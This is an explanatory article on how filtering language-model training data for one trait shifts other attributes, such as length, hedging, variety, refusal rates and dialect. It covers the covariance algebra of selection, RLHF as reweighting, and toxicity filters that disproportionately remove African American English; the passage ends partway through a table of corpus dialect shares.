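# Side effects of filtering training data for a single trait

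## What does a data filter do, and what counts as a side effect?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Developers rarely train on every example they collect. They score each one for a trait such as toxicity, helpfulness or brevity, keep those that score well and discard the rest. The rule or model that makes this choice is a filter, the trait is the target attribute, and the share of examples kept is the keep rate.

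When a filter keeps or removes an item because of one trait, it also keeps or removes all of the item's other traits. Suppose a filter removes web pages that contain insults, and those pages are mostly short forum posts. The remaining pages will then be longer on average. Length is an untargeted attribute, which is a measurable trait that nobody meant the filter to change. The difference in such a trait between the kept data and the original data is the selection shift.

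This happens with real filters. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that pick out "high-quality" web pages by comparing them with a trusted collection. One such collection was OpenOrca, a set of questions with AI-written answers. Its documents happen to be shorter than ordinary web pages, so the classifier learned to associate shortness with quality, and the filter favored short pages.

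### Where developers select text

Pretraining uses the most text of any training stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across as many as trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Filters at this stage can remove almost all of the text they are applied to. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through the steps that produce a well-known training set called DCLM-Baseline, and about 2.1 percent of the text remained.

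A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer by having it imitate example answers, which developers must choose. According to a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, some developers choose examples by simple rules, some by how predictable the text is to a language model, and some by having a stronger model grade each example.

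Preference data comes next, and consists of pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. In the usual procedure, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters place two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce that rating to a win or loss before training. They can also have raters grade each answer separately, then pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Either way, the preferred answer was only judged better than the one it was paired with, and both may be wrong.

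A reward model learns from these pairs to score any answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is still a form of selection, though there is no fixed dataset to filter. Because each new batch of answers comes from the updated model, a small bias in the scores can build up. In best-of-n, a simpler method, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, which amounts to a filter with a keep rate of 1 in n.

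### Four kinds of filter and one sentence

Here is an invented sentence to run through the main kinds of filter: "He be working late most nights, so you'll probably get the damn report on Friday." It contains a mild swear word and a hedge ("probably"). The "be" means that he works late habitually. It is a regular feature of African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use.

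A blocklist removes any sentence or document that contains a listed word. If "damn" is on the list, a filter that works on sentences removes a sentence that swears at a report, and one that works on whole documents removes the entire page. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports 395 million documents in a version of the web corpus C4 without its blocklist and 365 million with it, so about 92 percent remained.

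Other word rules require certain words to be present. One that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps a document only if it has at least two occurrences of common words from a set list ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"). It kept 50.4 percent of their sample. If the invented sentence were a complete document, it would pass with exactly two, "be" and "the", but it would fail if rewritten in standard English ("He works late most nights..."). Nobody designed the rule to favor AAE, and it very likely doesn't over whole web pages, but dialect can affect the result of even a rule this crude.

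Instead of a word list, a filter can use a classifier that scores each text, and remove any text that scores above a threshold. Jigsaw's Perspective API is a common choice for toxicity, which usually means rude or disrespectful language likely to make people leave a discussion. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) explains that this classifier was trained on online comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and that it wrongly flags some neutral text. If it gave the invented sentence a score of 0.55 out of 1, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the sentence, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would keep it.

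Many quality filters keep a top-scoring fraction of documents instead of using a fixed cutoff score. In the version that Nait Saada and colleagues analyze, a classifier learns to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, ranks every web document by its score, and keeps the best k percent. If the classifier were perfect, a document x would score p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)), where each p is the probability of drawing x from that collection. A document therefore ranks high if it is common in the trusted collection and rare on the ordinary web. The invented sentence would probably score low if the trusted collection were Wikipedia and higher if it were a discussion forum. Whether it is kept also depends on the other documents, since reaching the top tenth is easy when most of them are spam. The choice of trusted collection strongly affects what is kept, and *A Survey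 on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) says that "high-quality" has no clear definition in pretraining.

A human or model rater instead follows an instruction, such as to choose the more helpful of two answers. Suppose the user asked when the report would be ready, and the rater compares the invented sentence with "The report will be ready on Friday." If the rater picks the plain answer, the swear word, the hedge, the dialect and the explanation for the delay are all rejected together, and the label doesn't record the rater's reasons.

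Using a strong model to rate every document is expensive, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a cheaper classifier on those labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a document filter of this type, trained on 128,000 documents with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, filtering became substantially worse. A rater's mistakes can therefore affect whether the filter removes documents that the rater never labeled.

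### Measuring what nobody selected

Five untargeted attributes come up again and again in this research: length, hedging, variety, refusals and dialect. None of them has a clean measure.

Even length, which looks the easiest to measure, depends on the tokenizer, because researchers usually count tokens and each model family splits text differently. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, and that on most kinds of text the most and least compact tokenizers differ by about 20 to 50 percent. Using one tokenizer throughout solves most of this problem, but the same tokenizer can still use more tokens per word for one dialect than another. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared tweets in African American English (AAE) with standard English rewrites and found that AAE takes on average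 0.07 more tokens per word. A filter that removes AAE could therefore make documents look slightly shorter on average, even if the number of words per document stayed the same.

Hedging is wording that marks uncertainty. The simple method is to count words from a list, but the lists differ. *Who Flips?* (2026) includes "however", "but" and "while", which mark contrast at least as often as doubt. It also matches strings inside longer words, so "button" counts as a hedge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "probably". It matches only whole words and skips a hedge that closely follows a "not". The invented sentence has one hedge by the narrow list and none by the broad list, because "probably" is not on the broad list.

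A list of phrases can't settle what counts as a hedge, because that depends on context. In an example from Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, "I think it's a little odd" usually hedges, but much less so in reply to "So what do *you* think?" They tested model judges on people's spoken retellings of a cartoon. With the best prompt, only 61 percent of what GPT-4o marked as hedges matched the human coding. Newer judges do far better on easier material. In Liu and Cohan (2026), *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, a Gemini model extracted hedges from short written answers, and 97 percent of its extractions were right.

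Counting words like "probably" is a reasonable way to measure style but a weak way to measure uncertainty, because finding a hedge doesn't show how much doubt it expresses. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's real confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agreed. They then used the average confidence behind each hedge in one set of questions to predict confidence in others. For GPT-5, the typical error on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from a different one.

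The traditional measure of variety is the distinct score, the number of different words or phrases divided by the total number. The score tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur and the total rises faster than the number of different words. For example, if a source draws words at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, with each word equally likely, a sample of 1,000 words will score about 0.98 and a sample of 100,000 about 0.29, though the source is the same. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) proposed dividing instead by the number of different words that such a source would be expected to produce, which is V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C) for a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words. This removes most of the problem on some kinds of text, but the corrected score still fell with length on Twitter posts.

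A filter that changes text length will also appear to change variety, because repetition measures depend on length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), for example, full news articles scored as more repetitive than their own first three sentences.

The alternative is to measure variety by embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and researchers average the distances between texts. This measure can detect when two answers make the same point in different words. However, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that the individual numbers have no readable meaning and that the result depends on which of a vast number of embedding models the researcher picks.

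The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, or the share of answers in a dataset that are refusals. Phrase matching ("I cannot", "I am sorry") catches obvious refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes two alternatives: a classifier trained to recognize refusals, and a general-purpose model asked to judge each answer, which handles context-dependent refusals better. Answers that partly comply are harder to classify. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for answers that comply but add a disclaimer or ethical warning, whereas *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) counts partial and complete refusals together. Because of such differences, two studies could report different refusal rates for the same answers.

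Dialect coverage is the amount and kinds of text a dataset contains in each variety of a language. Large datasets have too many documents for people to read, so researchers use a classifier to estimate how likely each document is to be in a given dialect. These estimates can be badly wrong. When Deas and colleagues had native speakers check C4 documents that a classifier had flagged as African American English, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45 percent of them, depending on the classifier's score.

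### Data, models and scores

If a careful measurement shows a shift, it matters what has shifted. Discussions of filtering often treat three different kinds of shift as one.

Anyone with the original and filtered collections can measure a change in the data without training a model. One such change is that the OpenOrca filter favored short pages.

How a filter changes a model's behavior does not follow simply from how it changes the dataset, so the change has to be observed in a trained model. Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same 670-million-token sample of web text, unfiltered and after each of five filters. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given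 enough training, did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Most of the filters therefore helped the smallest model and hurt the larger ones, though they removed the same text in each case. The study measured how well models predict text in general, so it is not direct evidence about hedging or dialect, but it is a good reason not to infer a model's behavior from its dataset alone.

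Labels or scores can change while the text stays the same. A different group of raters, for example, may prefer different answers from the same pairs. Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words that occur only in AAE than to words that occur only in standard English. When the same models scored whole passages of reasoning, they often gave AAE lower scores, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. Finding out whether these scores affect a language model would require training one against them and checking the results. Lambert gives a reason to do so, warning that raters' biases, including a preference for long answers, can easily pass into the final model.

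Some side effects are harmless, some do damage, and a few are welcome. Removing insults might also remove a few exclamation marks, which probably harms no one. But Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic text also marginalized minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. Nait Saada and colleagues found a welcome side effect in their quality filters. The filters favored web pages resembling the best part of the trusted collection, which was the part least like ordinary web text, and models trained on those pages could outperform models trained on the trusted collection itself. Developers had used such filters for years without knowing they had this effect.

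## Why does selecting on one attribute change the others?

A filter shifts an untargeted attribute when its decisions vary with that attribute, whatever the reason. A few lines of algebra give the size of the shift. A geneticist published them to describe natural selection, but they also apply to filtering web pages.

### The covariance identity

Suppose a filter keeps each example with probability w. For a blocklist or a fixed threshold, w is always 0 or 1. If the filter keeps some borderline documents at random, w is between 0 and 1 for those documents. Let Y be any measurable attribute, such as length in tokens, and write E[...] for an average over the original data, so that E[w] is the keep rate. In a large dataset, the mean of Y among the kept examples is E[wY] / E[w], because each example counts in proportion to its probability of being kept.

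Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and its definition is Cov(Y, w) = E[wY] − E[w]E[Y]. Solve this for E[wY], divide by E[w], and the result is

mean of Y after filtering − mean of Y before filtering = Cov(Y, w) / E[w].

For example, suppose four kinds of answer are equally common, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and a filter keeps them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean length before filtering is 250 tokens. The covariance between length and keep probability is 25, and the overall keep rate is 0.5, so filtering raises the mean by 25/0.5 = 50 tokens, to 300.

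The target attribute enters the formula only through its effect on w. Anything else that affects w, including the classifier's mistakes, enters the same way. Y can also be a yes-or-no attribute, such as 1 if an answer is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. Its mean is then the share of answers that are refusals, and the formula gives the change in that share.

In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) derived the equation for the change in a gene's frequency between generations, with an organism's number of offspring in place of w. Price pointed out that it also covers selection that doesn't involve genes. For example, if students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, and the course doesn't change their IQs, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enroll and those who pass.

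If the course does change IQs, the equation needs a second term, the average change among the survivors. Describing a data filter sometimes requires this term too. A pipeline that cuts offensive sentences out of pages changes which pages remain and also shortens the pages it keeps.

Price thought that writing the equation with a covariance helped greatly with reasoning but not with calculation, and that is roughly true for filters too. A developer who already has the original and filtered datasets can subtract one mean from the other. Before filtering, the covariance helps the developer work out which attributes the filter is likely to change and by how much.

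### How large is the shift?

For a filter that keeps a top-scoring fraction, the identity takes a simple form if Y and the score jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve):

shift = correlation × selection intensity × standard deviation of Y.

Selection intensity is the difference between the average score of the kept examples and the average score of all examples, measured in standard deviations of the score. If scores are normally distributed, it depends only on the fraction of examples kept. When another attribute Y has a linear relationship with the score, an example that scores one standard deviation higher is, on average, r standard deviations higher in Y, where r is the correlation between the two. Filtering therefore shifts the average of Y by r times the selection intensity, in standard deviations of Y.

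Suppose a developer keeps the top 20 percent of answers by helpfulness score. The selection intensity is 1.40, meaning that the average score of the kept answers is 1.40 standard deviations above the overall mean. If the score has a correlation of 0.4 with length, and lengths have a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, mean length rises by 0.4 × 1.40 × 100 = 56 tokens, to 256. This happens even though the developer didn't select for length, and length explains only 16 percent of the variation in scores.

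The spread of lengths also narrows. Karl Pearson worked out the general formulas for normal distributions in a 1903 paper on natural selection and the organs of animals. *Note on Selection from a Multivariate Normal Population* (Aitken, 1934) gives them in a compact form. If selection reduces the variance of the score from 1 to s², the variance of an attribute that has correlation r with the score falls to 1 − r²(1 − s²) times its old value. Keeping the top 20 percent leaves s² at about 0.22, so the variance of length falls to 1 − 0.16 × 0.78 = 0.875 of what it was, and the standard deviation falls from 100 tokens to about 94.

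With the same correlation, other keep rates would give these results:

| Share kept | Selection intensity | Rise in mean length (tokens) | New standard deviation (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 14 | 97 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 32 | 95 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 56 | 94 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 70 | 93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 107 | 92 |

Most of the shift in mean length happens before the filter becomes very strict. A filter that keeps 1 percent of the data is twenty times as strict as one that keeps 20 percent, but it moves mean length less than twice as far.

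### A small group can lose a lot

Averages can hide what happens to a minority of documents. Suppose 1 percent of a collection is in some dialect, and a filter keeps 60 percent of those documents and 95 percent of the others. Out of every 10,000 documents, 100 are in the dialect. The filter keeps 60 of them and 9,405 of the other 9,900, so the dialect's share falls from 1 percent to 60 / 9,465, or about 0.63 percent.

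The covariance identity gives the same answer, a drop of 0.37 percentage points in the dialect's share. The filter has removed two-fifths of the dialect's documents, even though this drop looks negligible and the correlation between dialect and the keep decision is only −0.15. When a group is small, its own keep rate is a much better measure of its loss than either the correlation or the change in its share.

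Losses also compound when a pipeline has several filters. If a second filter had the same keep rates and acted independently of the first, the share would fall to about 0.40 percent.

### Zero correlation, nonzero shift

Filtering on a score can change an attribute that is uncorrelated with it, even though the normal formula gives a change of zero, so checking the correlation isn't enough. Suppose answers are split equally among low, middling and high scores. The low-scoring answers ramble and average 300 tokens, the middling ones are curt and average 150, and the high-scoring ones are thorough and average 300. The correlation between score and length is zero, but keeping only the high scorers raises the mean length from 250 tokens to 300.

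The covariance identity still holds here because it uses the keep decision, not the score, but the straight-line assumption fails. Aitken (1936), in *A further note on multivariate selection*, argued that Pearson's formulas for means and variances hold for any population, normal or not. The example shows that this claim is too strong, since the formula predicts no shift and the true shift is 50 tokens. The formula for the mean requires the average of Y to change in a straight line with the score, and the formula for the variance also requires the spread of Y to be the same at every score. Real text often breaks both conditions. Document lengths, for instance, usually have a long tail.

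A filter can also leave the mean length unchanged while removing much of the variation in length, if it removes the shortest and longest answers in balance. A developer can detect this by applying the identity to a different Y, such as whether an answer exceeds 500 tokens.

### RLHF as a soft filter

Similar algebra describes the goal of RLHF. The standard version trains the model to maximize average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

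For a given prompt, let p(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, and let r(y) be that answer's reward. The optimal model, q*, gives the answer a probability of

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any model q, the quantity that training tries to maximize equals β log Z − β KL(q, q*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at q = q*.

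The optimum is therefore the original model's own answers, reweighted by exp(r/β). This factor takes the place of w in the covariance identity. It can be larger than 1, but that makes no difference, because the identity divides by the average weight. If β is large compared with the spread of rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the shift in any attribute Y is approximately

Cov(Y, r) / β.

Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with length, which again has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, so the covariance is 40. With β = 2, answers get about 20 tokens longer. With β = 0.71, they get about 56 tokens longer, the same as after keeping the top fifth. If length and reward are jointly normal, these figures are exact, and the spread of lengths doesn't shrink as it does under a hard cutoff. Any preference raters have for long answers affects length through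 this covariance.

Reweighting differs from filtering because it can make a very rare answer common, whereas a filter can only keep documents already in the collection. With β = 0.5, reweighting multiplies the probability of an answer whose reward is 7 points above average by exp(14), or about 1.2 million, relative to an average answer. Reward models get little training on such rare answers, so their scores for them may be inaccurate.

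RLHF also reweights answers separately within each prompt. Suppose hard questions tend to get long answers with high rewards, and easy questions tend to get short answers with low rewards. Filtering a fine-tuning dataset by reward would then keep a larger share of the hard questions and make the average answer longer. RLHF doesn't change the mix of questions, so this association doesn't affect its optimum. Only the relation between length and reward among answers to the same question matters.

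Finally, q* is what perfect training would produce. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so a change that helps on one kind of question can spread to others where it doesn't help.

Best-of-n selects slightly less strongly than keeping the top 1/n of a large collection, because some batches of n contain nothing very good. For a normal distribution, the best of five draws averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, while the top fifth of a large collection averages 1.40. In the length example, best-of-5 would add about 47 tokens instead of 56.

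### Where the correlations come from

A covariance has the same effect on the data whatever produced it, but its cause matters a great deal to a developer who wants to avoid the side effect.

Sometimes two attributes are inherently linked. An answer that explains every step of a repair needs more words than one that skips half the steps. Selecting for completeness therefore also selects for length, and a more careful rater wouldn't change that. Avoiding the extra length would mean giving up some completeness.

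In other cases the scores are wrong. Treat each score as the true trait plus an error. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov(Y, score) = Cov(Y, trait) + Cov(Y, error).

The second part moves Y without improving the target attribute. If the errors are random, this part is zero and the noise weakens the side effect. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that random errors of measurement make an observed correlation smaller than the true one. If noise doubled the variance of the helpfulness scores in the earlier example, the correlation with length would drop from 0.4 to 0.28 and the shift from 56 tokens to 40. The gain in real helpfulness would shrink in the same proportion, so the side effect per unit of helpfulness gained would stay the same.

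Errors that vary with Y are worse. If a toxicity classifier scores harmless sentences in African American English (AAE) higher than harmless sentences in standard English, a filter will remove more AAE even if the two contain the same amount of abuse. The OpenOrca filter's bias toward short pages came from a related mistake.

A third possibility is that the two attributes have a common cause, which on the web is often the site that a page comes from. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* proves that pooling two sets of records creates a correlation between X and Y if the mean of each differs between the sets, even if X and Y are unrelated within each set.

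Suppose half the documents in a collection are forum posts averaging 100 tokens, and half are encyclopedia articles averaging 900. A toxicity filter keeps 50 percent of the posts and 95 percent of the articles, and within each site, length doesn't affect which documents it keeps. Mean length still rises from 500 tokens to 624. The developer could avoid this shift by filtering each site separately and keeping the same share of each, but this would leave more toxic text from the forum.

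Evolutionary biologists have to separate the same kinds of effect, since an animal with long legs may also be heavy. They use multiple regression to relate survival or reproduction to several traits at once, and call the resulting coefficients selection gradients. A developer could do the same with the decision to keep or discard each document. In the forum example, length would predict the decision on its own but would stop predicting it once the regression included the website. This method can only account for causes that the developer has measured.

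### Selection also creates correlations

Filtering changes how attributes relate to each other, as well as their averages. Suppose clarity and warmth are unrelated in a set of answers, and a rater's score is the sum of the two. If only the top-scoring answers are kept, any that aren't very clear must be very warm to have scored high enough. Clarity and warmth are then negatively related among the kept answers, although neither affects the other.

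Aitken gives the size of this effect for normal distributions. If two attributes have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the score and r₁₂ with each other, their covariance after selection is r₁₂ − r₁r₂(1 − s²), in units of their original standard deviations. In the example, r₁₂ is 0 and the other two correlations are both 0.71. Keeping the top 20 percent gives a covariance of −0.39. Because selection also makes both attributes less spread out, the correlation between them falls from 0 to −0.64.

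This can mislead anyone who studies a curated dataset. Someone who measured clarity and warmth only in the kept answers would conclude that warm answers tend to be unclear, and might design the next filter around that belief. A model trained on the kept answers might also learn the trade-off, though we can't tell from the algebra alone.

### What correlations have researchers measured?

All the correlations so far are invented. Measured ones are harder to come by, and most of them are small, with some important exceptions.

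Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples*, built a filter for training data for chatbots and scored each reply on seven attributes. They reported the correlations between all 21 pairs of attributes for a collection of film subtitles, using Kendall's tau, which compares how two attributes rank the same examples and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). For 17 of the pairs, tau was between −0.06 and 0.11. The other four were larger:

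| Pair of attributes | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Specificity and fluency | −0.451 |
| Specificity and coherence | −0.333 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.281 |
| Repetitiveness and coherence | −0.274 |

Shen and colleagues concluded that the attributes are in general not strongly correlated. That is fair for most pairs, but the correlation of −0.451 between fluency and specificity is substantial. If both attributes were normally distributed, it would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about −0.65. Their filter was quite mild, removing 26 percent of the subtitle data. Under the same assumption, removing the least fluent 26 percent would lower average specificity by nearly 0.3 standard deviations.

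Some of that correlation probably comes from the measurements themselves. The specificity score is high when a reply contains rare words. The fluency score is high when GPT-2, an early language model, assigns high probability to the reply's words. Rare words usually get low probability, so replies that score high on specificity would tend to score lower on fluency, even if people judged them perfectly fluent.

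The same study trained a small model on data filtered by one attribute at a time, and the results didn't match the correlations. Filtering for specificity barely changed how varied the model's replies were, with a distinct score for two-word phrases of 0.15 percent, against 0.16 percent without filtering. Filtering for fluency, which ought to favor bland replies, raised the score to 0.51 percent. This is weak evidence about filters in general because it comes from one small model and one dataset, but it is another case in which a shift in the data poorly predicted how the trained model would behave.

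The best-documented case for pretraining data is Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens. Its developers checked how often their filters flagged the same web documents, in samples totaling about 87 million documents, and found generally low correlations. However, the filters for hate speech and personal information tended to flag the same pages, probably because hate speech often targets particular people. The filters for malformed text and duplicates tended to flag different pages, since a page of random characters is malformed but rarely has an exact copy.

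Dolma's developers sorted pages into three groups by their resemblance to Wikipedia, which many people treat as a sign of quality. They expected their rules against malformed text to change the relative sizes of the groups, but the proportions stayed the same. The selection shift in resemblance to Wikipedia was therefore close to zero.

However, filters with low correlations flag different documents, so together they remove more text than filters that overlap. The strict version of Dolma's toxicity filters removed 29 to 35 percent of the text, and the lenient version removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the developers chose the lenient version because, with the strict one, the combined losses from all the filters would have left them short of tokens.

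Two filters can also be closely related even when the correlation between their decisions is low. If one filter flags 0.1 percent of documents and another flags 10 percent, the correlation can't exceed 0.095, even if the second filter flags every document that the first does. As with the dialect example, it is safer to look at the rates directly.

### When harder filtering backfired

Changes to traits that a filter doesn't target can eventually undo the filter's intended benefit. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) gave an early demonstration of this. At the time, many developers assumed that stricter quality filtering was always better, and GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7 percent of their Common Crawl data.

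Gao used a similar classifier, which scored web pages by their resemblance to OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Six versions of the filter discarded between 41 and 93 percent of documents. Each version supplied 40 gigabytes of training text, so stricter filtering didn't reduce the amount of training data. Gao tested the resulting models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, on 13 tests of language and knowledge. Average accuracy rose with moderate filtering and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every test, the strictest filter did not produce the best result.

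Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. A page can score well because it is good or because it superficially resembles the trusted collection, and a strict filter selects for both. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because selecting harder on a noisy score normally still raises true quality, though by less than it raises the score. For accuracy to fall, something else must go wrong, such as the filter removing a kind of text that the models needed.

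Gao found some evidence for such a loss by training a second classifier to recognize book-like text and applying it to the filtered collections. The share of book-like documents stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of pages, then dropped sharply. The share of documents resembling biomedical abstracts followed a similar pattern but began to fall sooner. In both cases the decline began before the models got worse at a related test, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

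The models were small and the classifier was crude by current standards, and the point at which filtering starts to hurt depends on both. The shape of the book result is probably of more lasting interest, because a developer who had tried only mild filters and extrapolated in a straight line would have predicted almost no loss of book-like text at any strictness.

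## Whose language disappears when toxic text is removed?

Toxicity filters remove some varieties of English, and text about some groups of people, at much higher rates than others. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE). Much of the disparity for AAE arises when people label the examples that a classifier will learn from.

A filter can remove text by a group without removing text about it, and vice versa. A gay man's diary may never contain the word "gay", while a page full of the word may come from someone who hates gay people. Researchers can rarely tell who wrote a web page, so they usually identify text by a group from its dialect. They usually identify text about a group from names and identity words. Dialect is a rough guide to authorship, because many African Americans write standard English online and other groups have adopted features of African American English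 (*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, 2025).

### How raters' judgments get into a filter

Toxicity classifiers usually learn from posts labeled by paid raters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labeled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and of 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of about 100,000.

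These correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech, so its AAE tweets were probably ruder than most. But among tweets that the raters had not labeled offensive, a classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on this collection labeled 46.3 percent of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in White-aligned English, the variety typical of tweets from mostly white areas. This test treats the raters' labels as correct, so the classifier's errors are in addition to any that the raters made.

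Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race. On average, it gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white people. The gap was wider in a different set of tweets sorted by dialect, at 38.7 percent against 18.5 percent. For both comparisons, Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They stated this assumption but did not test it.

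The experiment on raters avoids this problem because the tweets stay the same. Raters judged whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5 percent of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions included each tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1 percent when raters were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but their labels still depended on what they knew about the writer.

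According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, people who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate AAE as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the study behind that finding, also found that scores for anti-Black language from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the scale.

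A classifier can learn to treat identity words as signs of toxicity even if every label is right. For example, if most of the training comments that contain "transgender" are abusive, the classifier can end up flagging a clinic's website because it uses the word. The same review describes research from 2018 that found this effect.

Comparing sentences with the same meaning is the cleanest way to separate dialect from content. Speakers of AAE understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as a harmless way to say "I saw him yesterday", but Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent. *Not Safe for All* (2026) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, using filters that screen requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of harmless requests in standard English and 32.4 percent after translation into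 AAE. Its error rate also rose for Chicano English, but it barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter caught less of the toxic content when the requests were in dialect. These filters don't select training data, but the results show that dialect can raise or lower a score even when the meaning stays the same.

The older bias also persists in toxic-bert, a classifier that anyone can download. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets and found mean toxicity scores of 0.279 and 0.148, respectively. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep most of the AAE tweets. Nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, and the dialect labels came from the same 2016 classifier. That classifier labeled a tweet as AAE when its only text was "Smh", an abbreviation of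 "shaking my head" that people use in many varieties of English.

### The word list behind C4

A blocklist needs no raters or training, but it can have a similar effect. The blocklist used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep rude words out of search-engine suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list, again using the 2016 dialect classifier. The list had removed 42 percent of the documents in AAE, 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

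C4's language filter probably removed more AAE, which these figures don't count. The filter kept only pages that a detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, cite evidence that widely used detectors are more likely to misclassify AAE as another language. Both versions of C4 had already passed through this filter, so comparing them can't show how much AAE it removed.

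Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Clusters of mostly sexual content held only 31 percent of the documents. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

They counted 22 kinds of identity mention. Mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, more so than mentions of race or ethnicity. They then read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of these, 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" documents were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about marriage or dating. This small sample suggests that the list removed a good deal of innocent text, along with a larger amount that its makers wanted to exclude.

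### How much AAE is left?

Deas and colleagues extended the count to 12 open pretraining corpora. The table lists C4 twice, with and without its blocklist. The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb, OLMo-mix and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples.

| Corpus | Documents | Share classified as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
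| C4 without blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
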